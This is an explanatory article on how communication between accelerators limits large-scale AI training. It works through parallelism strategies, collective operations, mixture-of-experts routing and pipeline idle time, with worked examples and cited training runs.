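# Interconnect bandwidth in frontier AI training, and how sparse updates could reduce the need for it

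## How many chips train one model

No single chip can train a large model, so developers spread the calculation over thousands of accelerators (chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's datacenter GPUs or Google's TPUs). These chips have to combine their results repeatedly throughout training, and the links and switches that carry this traffic are called the interconnect. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the chips can pass data to one another. If it is too low, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

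Developers have usually dealt with this by placing the chips close together and connecting them with very fast links. That is getting harder. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are turning to networks that join sites in different regions. Chips can instead send less data, either by exchanging results less often or by exchanging only a small share of each update, which researchers call a sparse update. How much these methods save depends on what the chips would otherwise have to send in each training step.

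### One training step

A language model is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications arranged in layers. The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a 2025 open-source guide to training on GPU clusters, divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers in order and the model predicts each next token. Each layer passes intermediate results, called activations, to the next. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would lower the model's error on this batch. Finally, the optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into changes, updates the parameters, and the next batch begins.

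Batches are large because a gradient computed from little text is noisy. The *Playbook* gives 4 to 60 million tokens as the usual range. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which comes to about 350,000 steps. DeepSeek used about 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, or roughly 230,000 steps. In ordinary training, each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so steps cannot run in parallel. Chips can only split the work within a step, and they must combine their results before the next step starts.

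### Why one chip would take centuries

Engineers count arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one a multiplication or an addition. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. EleutherAI's *transformer math* gives the formula as C = 6PD, where C is the total FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

The factor of six comes from counting matrix products, as in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass adds 4 FLOP because it needs two products of the same size, one for the gradient of the layer's parameters and one for the gradient of its inputs, which is needed to continue the calculation into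 the previous layer.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the same text. In a large model with layers about 8,000 numbers wide, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined only when the text reaches about 64,000 tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, P should count only the parameters that each token uses, because these models send each token through a few of many "expert" sub-networks.

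Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 has a peak rate of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a single H100 running continuously at its peak would need about 200 years. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates that 18,823 of Google's TPU v5p chips, running at half their peak, could train the model in 17 days. The estimate assumes a batch of 16 million tokens, which means about 940,000 steps, so the chips have about 1.6 seconds per step to do their arithmetic and combine their results.

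Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any run it knew of at the time. One H100 running at peak would need 16,000 years to do that much computation. Finishing in 100 days at 40% of peak would take about 146,000 H100s. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the newest models probably took more compute than Grok 4.

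### Why one chip would not have the memory

A developer with centuries to spare would still be stuck, because the model does not fit on the chip. Most large runs use mixed precision: 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) for the bulk of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers (4 bytes) where rounding errors would otherwise build up. With Adam, a very common optimiser, each parameter then takes up:

| What the chip stores | Bytes per parameter |
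|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Exact copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Wojdyla (2026) calculates in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters takes almost 8 TiB of memory (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). One Nvidia B200 has 185 GiB, so at least 44 would be needed before any training data arrived. The total includes all the parameters, even those of experts that a given token never reaches. By the *Playbook*'s figures, even a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB, more than the 80 GB of an H100.

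Sixteen bytes per parameter is the usual figure, but the total varies. Some software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the gradients, which brings it to 20, and DeepSeek-V3's partly 8-bit scheme needs 15. How To Scale Your Model counts only 10, because it leaves out the gradients and the 32-bit copy of the weights. Its estimate that a 96 GB TPU could train a model of about 9 billion parameters is therefore high; at 16 bytes per parameter, the limit is 6 billion.

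The chips also need memory for activations, which the backward pass uses again. For a model with 64 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and a batch of 4 million tokens, How To Scale Your Model gives a figure of 84 TB if the chips keep every activation. In practice, they keep a fraction and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which saves memory but requires extra arithmetic.

### Bandwidth and latency

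A link's bandwidth is how many bytes it carries per second, and its latency is the delay before the first byte arrives. How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them* puts the latency of one hop between neighbouring TPUs at about a microsecond. A link of 45 GB per second moves 45 kilobytes in that time. More bandwidth hardly speeds up messages smaller than this, but the exchanges in training are mostly much larger, so the time they take depends mainly on bandwidth.

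Published link speeds are easy to misread. Network equipment is usually rated in gigabits per second, while accelerator makers tend to quote gigabytes, which are eight times larger. Some figures also count one direction and others add up both. In the cluster Wojdyla describes, each GPU has 900 GB per second inside a rack and 50 GB per second between racks, each in one direction, a ratio of 18 to 1. The same two links could appear in brochures as "1,800 gigabytes" (both directions) and "400 gigabits" (one direction), and someone who compared only the numbers would think the ratio was 4.5 to 1.

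### What the chips exchange

Chips in training rarely send one another single messages. They take part in collective operations, in which every chip in a group contributes data and receives some. Four of these account for most of the traffic, and NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* defines them for the company's own communication software. Suppose that chips A, B, C and D each hold a list of four numbers:

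| Chip | At the start | After reduce-scatter | After all-reduce | After all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1111 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1, 10, 100, 1000 |
| B | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 2222 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 2, 20, 200, 2000 |
| C | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 3333 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 3, 30, 300, 3000 |
| D | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 | 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 4, 40, 400, 4000 |

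An all-reduce leaves every chip with the sum of all the lists. When each list is a gradient computed from a different part of the batch, this gives every chip the same combined gradient. A reduce-scatter computes the same sums but leaves each chip with only its own portion. In an all-gather, each chip starts with one portion and ends with all of them, without any arithmetic. It would turn the table's third column into its fourth, so a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives the same result as an all-reduce. In an all-to-all, each chip sends different data to every other chip, as when tokens go to the chips that hold their experts.

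A common way to do an all-reduce is to arrange the chips in a ring, where A sends only to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. To total the first number in each list, B sends its 10 to C, C adds 100 and sends 110 to D, and D adds 1000 and sends 1110 to A, which adds its own 1 to get 1111. Meanwhile, the second numbers are added in the same way from C round to B, the third from D to C, and the fourth from A to D, so every link is in use. After three transfers each chip holds one finished total, which completes the reduce-scatter. Three more transfers pass the totals round the ring until every chip has all four.

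For N chips and data of size K, each transfer moves one piece of size K/N, and each half of the operation takes N − 1 transfers. Each chip therefore sends

2 × (N − 1) × K/N

which is 1.5 times K for four chips and 1.998 times K for a thousand. It never reaches 2K. If every chip simply sent its whole list to every other, a thousand chips would each send 999K. A reduce-scatter or an all-gather on its own costs half as much as the all-reduce, (N − 1)/N times the full data. So does an all-to-all when each chip sends straight to every other, since each keeps one piece in N and sends the rest. NVIDIA's test code uses these same factors to convert measured times into link speeds, according to a thread on the company's developer forum, *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*

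A large all-reduce thus takes about 2K divided by the bandwidth, almost regardless of the number of chips. Latency in a ring, however, grows with the number of chips. A ring of a thousand chips needs 1,998 transfers one after another, which at a microsecond each take about 2 milliseconds even for a tiny message.

### Computing against communicating

Whether an exchange slows training down depends on how long the arithmetic around it takes. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* compares two times:

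- computing time = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per second of the chip
- communication time = bytes to send ÷ bytes per second of the link

If the chip can compute and communicate at the same time, the work takes as long as the slower of the two. If it must do one after the other, the work takes the sum of both times. The work is compute-bound when computation takes longer and communication-bound when communication does. Because the sum is at most twice the longer time, overlapping the two can at most halve the total.

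One of the textbook's examples shows how matrix size can determine whether communication or arithmetic limits speed. Two TPUs share a matrix multiplication. Each does half of the work, sends its partial sums to the other and adds what it receives. Each performs 197 trillion FLOP per second and sends 45 GB per second. The first matrix is 1,024 by 8,192 and the second is 8,192 by 8,192. The arithmetic takes 0.35 milliseconds and the exchange takes 0.37, so the pair is just communication-bound. The job takes 0.37 milliseconds if the two steps overlap and 0.72 if they don't. Doubling the dimension along which the chips add up products doubles the arithmetic to 0.70 milliseconds. The exchange still takes 0.37 because the result is the same size, so arithmetic is now the limit even though the link is no faster.

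A chip can overlap communication with computation only while it has work that does not depend on the data in transit. Gradients suit this well. The backward pass finishes the last layer first, so the chips can combine that layer's gradients while they compute those of earlier layers, and the combined result is not needed until the optimiser runs. Overlap is harder when the next multiplication needs data that is still in transit. Each chip also has a limited amount of computation to overlap with communication. How To Scale Your Model points out that adding chips leaves less computation for each one, while the communication does not shrink with it. A cluster can therefore go from compute-bound to communication-bound just by growing.

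The usual measure of training efficiency is utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful training work. Suppose 1,000 H100s train a 70-billion-parameter model at 900,000 tokens per second. The useful work is 6 × 70 billion × 900,000, or 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, against a combined peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁷, so utilisation is 38%. This measure excludes recomputed activations, which hardware utilisation includes. H100s and B200s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their advertised peak, so 100% utilisation is out of reach. The network does not cause all of the remaining loss, since slow software and uneven loads also leave chips idle. Wojdyla's 535-billion-parameter run reached 21.5% utilisation.

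### Four ways to divide the work

Developers split a training step along four lines, and usually combine several of them.

- **Data parallelism** gives each chip or group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch, and the copies then combine their gradients.
- **Tensor parallelism** divides the matrices of a single layer among chips, which exchange activations within every layer.
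- **Expert parallelism** places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.
- **Pipeline parallelism** places successive layers on different chips, which pass activations along from one stage to the next.

Plain data parallelism saves time but no memory, because every copy of the model is complete. A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, splits the weights, gradients and optimiser values across the chips and gathers each layer's weights shortly before use. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) advises users of Argonne National Laboratory's machines to start with data parallelism, then move to the sharded form, and add tensor and then pipeline parallelism only when memory limits require it. He recommends keeping tensor parallelism within a single server because it requires chips to exchange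 data in every layer.

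## Traffic inside a layer: tensor and expert parallelism

Tensor parallelism and expert parallelism both split the work of a single layer across several chips. The chips must exchange activations before they can finish each layer, in both the forward and the backward pass.

### Splitting a layer's matrices

A layer has two blocks, attention and a feed-forward network, and both begin and end with a matrix product. In the feed-forward network, a nonlinear function between the two products changes each number separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero.

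Tensor parallelism divides a feed-forward network's first matrix by columns and its second by rows. Suppose chips A and B share a tiny network this way, and each starts with a copy of a token's activations, (1, 2).

1. Chip A holds the left column of the first matrix, (3, 1), and computes 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Chip B holds the right column, (1, 1), and gets 3.
2. Each chip applies the nonlinear function to its own number. Both numbers are positive, so they stay the same.
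3. Chip A holds the top row of the second matrix, (2, 1), and computes 5 × (2, 1) = (10, 5). Chip B holds the bottom row, (1, 2), and gets (3, 6).
4. The correct output is the sum, (13, 11). Neither chip has it yet, so they do an all-reduce.

The column split comes first because it gives each chip finished numbers, so the chip can apply the nonlinear function straight away. A row split would give each chip partial sums, which the chips would have to add together in an extra exchange in the middle of the block before applying the function. For example, if one chip had 4 and the other had −1, replacing negatives with zero before adding would give 4 + 0 = 4 instead of the correct 3.

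Attention divides in much the same way. Its several "heads" run independently, so each chip takes a few whole heads and the matching rows of the output matrix. A second all-reduce then sums the results.

In the backward pass, each chip can compute the gradients of its own columns and rows without any exchange. But every column contributes to the gradient of the block's input, and each chip has only some of the columns. The chips therefore have to add their contributions before they can continue into the previous block. This takes one all-reduce per block, so each layer needs two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

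NVIDIA's figures for running a trained model fit this count. When two GPUs share Llama 3.1 70B, each sends up to 20 GB to process a query of about 8,000 tokens. The model has 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, so two all-reduces per layer at 2 bytes per number come to 21 GB.

### A worked example

This example uses the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide. Eight chips train the model on 8,192 tokens, and each chip performs 400 trillion FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

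- Each all-reduce covers 8,192 × 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes, or 268 MB.
- Four all-reduces in each of 126 layers make 504.
- In a ring of eight, each chip sends 2 × 7/8 × 268 MB, or 470 MB, per all-reduce. Over all 504, that is 237 GB.
- The arithmetic takes 6 × 405 billion × 8,192 FLOP, or 2.0 × 10¹⁶, which keeps the eight chips busy for 6.2 seconds.

The next table shows how long the sending takes on three kinds of link, and what share of the time the chips would spend computing if they could not send and compute at the same time.

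| Link, one direction per chip | Time to send 237 GB | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 450 GB/s (NVLink on an H100) | 0.5 seconds | 92% |
| 50 GB/s (400-gigabit InfiniBand) | 4.7 seconds | 57% |
| 60 Mbit/s (a home internet upload) | almost 9 hours | 0.02% |

Eight H100s could not hold a model this large, so developers would give each group of eight only some of the layers. The comparison stays the same because each layer requires its own arithmetic and four exchanges.

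Latency alone would rule out tensor parallelism over the internet. If transfers took no time, the chips would do an all-reduce about every 12 milliseconds. But an all-reduce in a ring of eight takes 14 transfers, one after another. With a delay of 10 milliseconds per transfer, the 504 all-reduces in a step would add 71 seconds to its 6 seconds of arithmetic, regardless of bandwidth. Compressing the activations would reduce the bytes sent but not this delay.

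### Wider layers help, more chips hurt

A simple formula gives the balance between computing and sending for models of other sizes. In the example, each layer has 3.2 billion parameters, about 12 times the square of its width, and layers of this design keep roughly that proportion. If d is the width, training takes 6 × 12d² = 72d² FLOP per token in each layer, which N chips share. Each chip sends 16d × (N − 1)/N bytes per token in the layer's four all-reduces. Dividing the two times gives

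computing time ÷ sending time = 4.5 × d × B ÷ (F × (N − 1))

where B is the number of bytes a chip can send per second and F is the number of FLOP it performs per second. The number of tokens cancels out, so a larger batch does not help. It adds as much to the traffic as to the arithmetic, whereas the gradients that copies of a model exchange stay the same size however large the batch.

A layer twice as wide has four times the arithmetic but only twice the activations, so the ratio doubles. Adding chips lowers it, and so do faster chips unless their links improve at the same rate. For chips that perform 400 trillion FLOP per second, the formula gives these ratios:

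| Layer width | Chips sharing the layer | Ratio at 450 GB/s | Ratio at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| 16,384 | 16 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Over 50 GB/s links, the ratio of computing time to sending time falls below 1 once 16 chips share a layer, even a very wide one. Sending then takes longer than computing, which is why developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server.

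Even at a ratio slightly above 1, these exchanges can still slow training, because they are hard to overlap with arithmetic. The next block needs the sum that the all-reduce produces, and NVIDIA says the GPU's matrix units often sit idle until it arrives. Developers can split the batch in two, so that the chips compute one half while they exchange the results for the other. But the smaller matrix products are less efficient, and the exchange takes some memory bandwidth and processing units away from the arithmetic.

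NVIDIA estimates that its 20 GB would take 22 milliseconds through a switch that gives each GPU its full link speed, and 150 milliseconds over a direct connection between two GPUs. Both estimates add the speeds of the two directions together, so the real times would probably be about twice as long, but the ratio between them would be the same. When NVIDIA modeled the performance of Llama 3.1 70B on two H200s, the switch multiplied throughput by up to 1.5, much less than the sevenfold difference in bandwidth, because part of the time is spent on arithmetic.

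### Sending tokens to experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts take the place of the feed-forward network. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trains such models. With the experts on different chips, the forward pass through a layer goes as follows:

1. A small learned network called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the highest-scoring ones, often eight.
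2. In an all-to-all known as dispatch, each chip sends a copy of the token's activations to every chip that holds one of the chosen experts.
3. The experts process the tokens they have received.
4. In a second all-to-all, known as combine, the results return to the token's original chip, which weights them by the router's scores and adds them up.

The backward pass sends gradients along the same routes in reverse, so it also needs four exchanges per layer. Chips that discard a whole layer's activations and recompute them later must also repeat the dispatch and combine. In a test on four B300 GPUs, Tao and colleagues found that recomputing every layer cut peak memory by a quarter and throughput by a fifth.

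Developers accept this traffic because experts let them enlarge a model without adding much arithmetic per token. These models are becoming sparser. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or 3.1%. Memory needs therefore grow faster than arithmetic, and developers have to spread the experts over more chips. Existing training systems were losing efficiency as these models grew and hardware changed, so ByteDance built *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), a production system that focuses on making communication more efficient.

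The balance between computing and sending works out differently from that of tensor parallelism. An expert usually consists of three matrices, each d by h, where h is the expert's inner width. Training takes 18dh FLOP for each token the expert processes. The token's activations, or their gradients, travel four times at 2 bytes per number, which is 8d bytes. For a large group of chips,

computing time ÷ sending time ≈ 2.25 × h × B ÷ F

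The ratio of arithmetic time to sending time doesn't depend on the model's width or the number of chips. Adding chips reduces how many experts each one stores, but with even routing each chip still sends and processes about as many tokens as before. The experts' inner width, h, matters most. With h = 2,000 and chips performing 400 trillion FLOP per second, the experts' arithmetic takes about 5 times as long as the sending at 450 GB/s, but only about half as long at 50 GB/s. Designs that use many small experts have a lower ratio. The ratio for a whole layer is somewhat higher, because attention and any experts that process every token add arithmetic that the formula leaves out.

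### Moving tokens or moving weights

Sharded data parallelism, the main alternative for a model too large for one chip, moves weights between chips instead of tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, every chip must therefore gather all of a layer's experts, although each token uses only a few.

This became a problem for Open Athena, the organisation whose 535-billion-parameter run Wojdyla describes. It first planned to use only sharded data parallelism, and the largest model that would fit in one rack had 360 billion parameters, about 97% of them in experts. Training a larger model would have required gathering weights over the much slower links between racks, and gathered weights also take up memory while a chip is using them. Expert parallelism avoids gathering the experts' weights, and it let Open Athena train the 535-billion-parameter model with about the same arithmetic per token as the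 smaller model, at around 23 billion active parameters.

The token traffic in that run was still large. In Wojdyla's example, 64 GPUs in a rack share 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 65,536 tokens per GPU. Each token goes to eight of 384 experts as 3,072 numbers of 2 bytes. Each GPU therefore sends 3.2 GB per dispatch in every layer. This takes about 3.6 milliseconds at the 900 GB/s available inside the rack, and would take 64 milliseconds over the 50 GB/s links between racks. Open Athena had already halved the traffic by projecting tokens from the model's normal width of 6,144 numbers to 3,072 before sending them.

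Tao and colleagues compared sharded data parallelism with expert parallelism on a single server with eight B300 GPUs. They held the active parameters at about 3.2 billion and increased the number of experts from 8 to 128, which raised the total parameters from 4.6 to 47 billion. Utilisation fell steadily under sharded data parallelism but stayed at 42 to 44% when the experts were spread over the eight GPUs. The test used random routing, which spreads tokens almost evenly, and each data point came from a single run.

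Another single-server run suggests that expert parallelism can leave training speed almost unchanged when the links are fast. With a full copy of all 32 experts on every GPU, each GPU used 129 GiB of memory at peak and processed 53,512 tokens per second. Spreading the experts over eight GPUs reduced the peak to 78 GiB per GPU, and each processed 54,063 tokens per second. Each GPU had to send tokens in every layer, but it had far fewer expert gradients to combine and weights to update at the end of the step.

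### Uneven load

A trained router does not spread tokens evenly. All the chips in a group have to wait for the busiest one, so if one chip receives 30% more tokens than average, the expert part of the layer takes roughly 30% longer for the whole group.

Developers limit this by setting a capacity, the maximum number of tokens an expert or a chip can receive. Tokens beyond that are dropped and miss that expert's contribution. Ai2 sets one limit for all the experts on a chip. If a chip holds two experts, and five tokens choose one while one token chooses the other, separate limits of three would drop two tokens even though the second expert had room, whereas a shared limit of six would drop none.

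Open Athena's run dropped 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. Each token has eight assignments per layer, so if the drops were random, about a quarter of the tokens would lose at least one expert in each layer. Two additional experts process every token regardless.

Developers also train the router to balance the load by adding a penalty for uneven routing to the model's training objective. The penalty multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average router score and adds up the results. Training can directly adjust only the scores, since the shares come from counting which experts the router picked. Tao and colleagues found that the penalty can fall while the load becomes less even, a failure they call token gerrymandering. They gave a mathematical example and observed the failure in one training run.

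Random routing therefore makes a system look faster than it would be with a learned router. When Tao and colleagues switched to a learned router, throughput dropped by about 1% in a small model with all the experts on each GPU, and by about 9% in a larger model with the experts spread over eight GPUs.

### Training speeds on three clusters

Ai2 released its redesigned software in October 2026 (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*). On Ai2's cluster, NVLink connects only the eight B300 GPUs within each server. For traffic between servers, each GPU has an 800-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand adapter, which carries about 100 GB/s. In most configurations, Ai2 spreads the experts over the eight GPUs of a server so that their traffic stays on NVLink. It uses no tensor parallelism, because each expert fits on one GPU and the extra all-reduces would compete for the same links.

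| Total parameters | Active parameters | GPUs | GPUs sharing the experts | Pipeline stages | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 billion | 1.6 billion | 16 | 1 | 1 | 40.1% |
| 40.9 billion | 4.3 billion | 128 | 8 | 1 | 37.4% |
| 137 billion | 7.4 billion | 128 | 8 | 4 | 37.5% |
| 296 billion | 15.1 billion | 512 | 8 | 4 | 34.1% |
| 1.2 trillion | 58.4 billion | 512 | 8 | 8 | 38.1% |
| 2.38 trillion | 58.4 billion | 512 | 32 | 8 | 30.6% |

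These are the best rates Tao and colleagues observed, all with random routing, so a real training run would be slower. The two largest models did part of their arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which is faster, but their utilisation in the table is calculated against the same 16-bit peak as the others. The largest run spread its experts over four servers and lasted only nine steps. Its lower utilisation is consistent with traffic leaving the server, although it also had twice as many experts as the 1.2-trillion model.

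Even inside a server, moving tokens can take longer than computing on them. In one forward pass through a layer with 128 experts on eight GPUs, dispatch and combine together took 5.9 milliseconds, while the experts' arithmetic took less than 4. The two all-to-alls took 3.9 of the 5.9 milliseconds, and rearranging the tokens before and after each transfer took the other 2. Faster links would not shorten the rearranging. Ai2 now writes each token directly to its place in the destination chip's memory, which cut the total for dispatch and combine to 4.7 milliseconds. Each total comes from a single profile, and the two profiles were run on different servers.

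Ai2 also tried running the transfers and the computation at the same time. In a test on 16 GPUs, the experts' matrix products ran 23 to 27% slower while tokens were moving. Overlapping could still save time, since dispatch and the matrix products took 5.8 milliseconds when overlapped and 7.8 when run one after the other. But when Ai2 divided the tokens of a whole layer into four groups and overlapped their transfers with computation, the forward pass took 60.2 milliseconds instead of 56.8. The smaller groups made the matrix products less efficient, and Ai2 could not separate this effect from the competition between transfers and computation. It kept the simpler schedule, in which the chips transfer first and then compute.

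Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, had more success. Its *mixture of kittens* describes software that overlaps the two inside a single GPU program and raised training throughput by a factor of 1.41 on several racks of 72 GPUs. The software also removed delays between the CPU and the GPU, so overlap probably accounts for only part of the gain. Ai2 had built a prototype of a similar program but dropped it because it would have needed far more work to support real training.

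Open Athena reached 21.5% utilisation, well below Ai2's figures, even though its racks had much larger groups of GPUs on fast links. This gap is weak evidence about either design, because Ai2's rates come from random routing on different GPUs and models, while Open Athena's comes from an actual training run with a learned router.

JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Germany, has the slowest links of the three clusters. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how a European consortium prepared to train a model there with 952 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are used for each token. Each copy of the model occupies 384 Nvidia GH200s in 96 servers. The four GPUs in a server exchange data at 150 GB/s, but each has only about 25 GB/s to the rest of the machine. The model's 16-bit weights total 1.9 TB, so a GPU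 that gathered all of them over its 25 GB/s link would need 76 seconds for a single pass through the model.

The experts have an inner width of 1,792. At 400 trillion FLOP per second, the formula above gives a ratio of 1.5 for traffic inside a server and 0.25 for traffic between servers. Sending data between servers would therefore take four times as long as the experts' arithmetic, so the consortium had to overlap as much of this traffic as possible with other computation.

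The consortium's first attempts processed 90 tokens per second on each GPU, and it eventually reached about 1,300. By the 6PD rule, utilisation rose from about 2% to 26%. The rule leaves out attention, which takes a large share of the arithmetic in sequences of 65,536 tokens, so the true figures are higher. The links stayed the same throughout, so the fourteenfold gain came entirely from software. One change to how the optimiser's data was stored made most of the optimiser's communication unnecessary. Another moved saved activations into the memory of the CPU attached to each GPU, over a 900 GB/s link that is 36 times as fast as the connection to other servers. The consortium also freed about 14 GiB of memory per GPU by changing how its software prepares to gather weights.

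## Traffic between copies and stages of a model, and why the chips wait

Tensor and expert parallelism require exchanges in every layer. Data parallelism needs only one large exchange per training step, and pipeline parallelism passes small messages from one group of layers to the next, so both can run over the slower network between servers. Their main drawback is that chips spend time waiting for one another. In synchronous training, every chip must finish a step before any chip starts the next.

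### Combining the gradients

In data parallelism, every copy of the model makes the same update after the all-reduce, so the copies stay identical.

Suppose each copy of the 405-billion-parameter model occupies 128 chips, in 16 servers of eight. Each server holds about eight of the 126 layers and uses tensor parallelism to split each layer across its chips. A run with 128 copies sharing a batch of 16.8 million tokens needs 16,384 chips, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

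- Each copy processes 131,072 tokens per step, which takes 6.2 seconds if each chip performs 400 trillion FLOP per second.
- Each chip holds 3.2 billion parameters, so its gradients take up 6.3 GB at 2 bytes each.
- In the all-reduce, each chip sends about twice that, or 12.7 GB. It exchanges data only with the chips that hold the same part of the model in other copies.

Sending 12.7 GB takes 0.25 seconds at 50 GB/s, and the chips can send most of it during the backward pass. Over a home connection with a 60 Mbit/s upload speed, sending the same data takes 28 minutes.

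The size of the model doesn't affect this balance. Each copy does 6 FLOP per parameter for every token, and sends about 4 bytes per parameter in every step. If T is the number of tokens a copy processes per step, and B and F are the speeds of a chip's link and its arithmetic as before, then

computing time ÷ sending time = 1.5 × T × B ÷ F

At 50 GB/s, the two times are equal when each copy processes about 5,300 tokens per step. At 60 Mbit/s, each copy would need 36 million tokens per step, more than twice the whole batch in the example. Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens, because the copies must combine the gradients of every expert even though each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters per token, so it would need 18 times as many tokens as a dense model.

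### Sharding the model across the copies

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes a way to divide the optimiser values among the copies without extra traffic. The chips pause halfway through the all-reduce, after the reduce-scatter, when each chip has the finished gradients for its own portion of the parameters. Each chip updates only that portion, so it needs optimiser values only for those parameters. The all-gather then distributes the new weights instead of the gradients.

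In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip gathers a layer's weights twice per step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then combines the gradients. These three operations send 1.5 times as much data as a single all-reduce. If the chips process the batch in several portions and discard the weights after each, they have to gather them again for every portion.

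Each of a server's eight chips can fetch an eighth of the weights over the network and share them over NVLink, so the server has 400 GB/s in total. Even so, if the 16,384 chips used only this method, sending would take 6.1 seconds per step, almost as long as the arithmetic. With a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, the same batch would keep only about 900 chips busy. Developers of large models therefore usually combine sharding with other kinds of parallelism.

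### Pipelines and their idle time

In the 405B example, the 16 servers of each copy form a pipeline. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, a server passes 268 MB of activations to the next one, and each of its chips sends an eighth of that. Over a full step, including the gradients sent back, each chip sends 1.1 GB, about a twelfth of what it sends in the all-reduce. These small messages also make pipelines attractive for splitting a model across machines connected by the internet.

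The drawback is that a stage has nothing to do until the previous one delivers. If the whole batch went through at once, only one of the 16 servers would be working at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so that the second server can start on the first microbatch while the first server starts on the second. The last of N stages still waits for N − 1 turns before its first microbatch arrives, and then has m microbatches to process. The idle share of the time, known as the pipeline bubble, is

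(N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches of one sequence each, the chips are idle 48% of the time. Interleaving reduces this by giving each server several separate groups of layers, so each microbatch goes through the servers more than once. With eight groups per server, idle time falls to about 10%, but traffic between servers grows about eightfold.

Another method reorders the backward pass. The previous stage needs only the gradient of the layer's inputs, so a server can postpone computing the gradient of its weights until it would otherwise be idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report that this can remove the bubble entirely, but it requires about twice the memory and at least 31 microbatches for 16 stages.

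### What old gradients do to learning

Chips could avoid much of this waiting if they continued without the latest update. Their gradients would then be stale, meaning computed from weights that had since changed.

Suppose a model has one parameter, its best value is 0, and the gradient equals its current value. If training starts at 4 and subtracts the gradient, it reaches 0 in one step. But if each gradient arrives one step late, the second update subtracts 4 again and overshoots. The parameter goes 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4, 4, 0 and so on without settling. Smaller updates would let it settle, but over many steps.

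The harm a delay does depends heavily on the optimiser. Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, trained models of 135 million and 360 million parameters with gradients one step old. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, the delay raised the larger model's loss (its average prediction error) from 2.61 to 2.89. The smaller model did slightly better without a delay, at 2.88. With Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, the delay raised the larger model's loss by only 0.012.

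Zmushko and colleagues then trained a 10-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 200 billion tokens with Muon and a correction for the delay. At each step, the correction applies the latest available update twice and subtracts the one before it. The run ended with the same loss as synchronous training.

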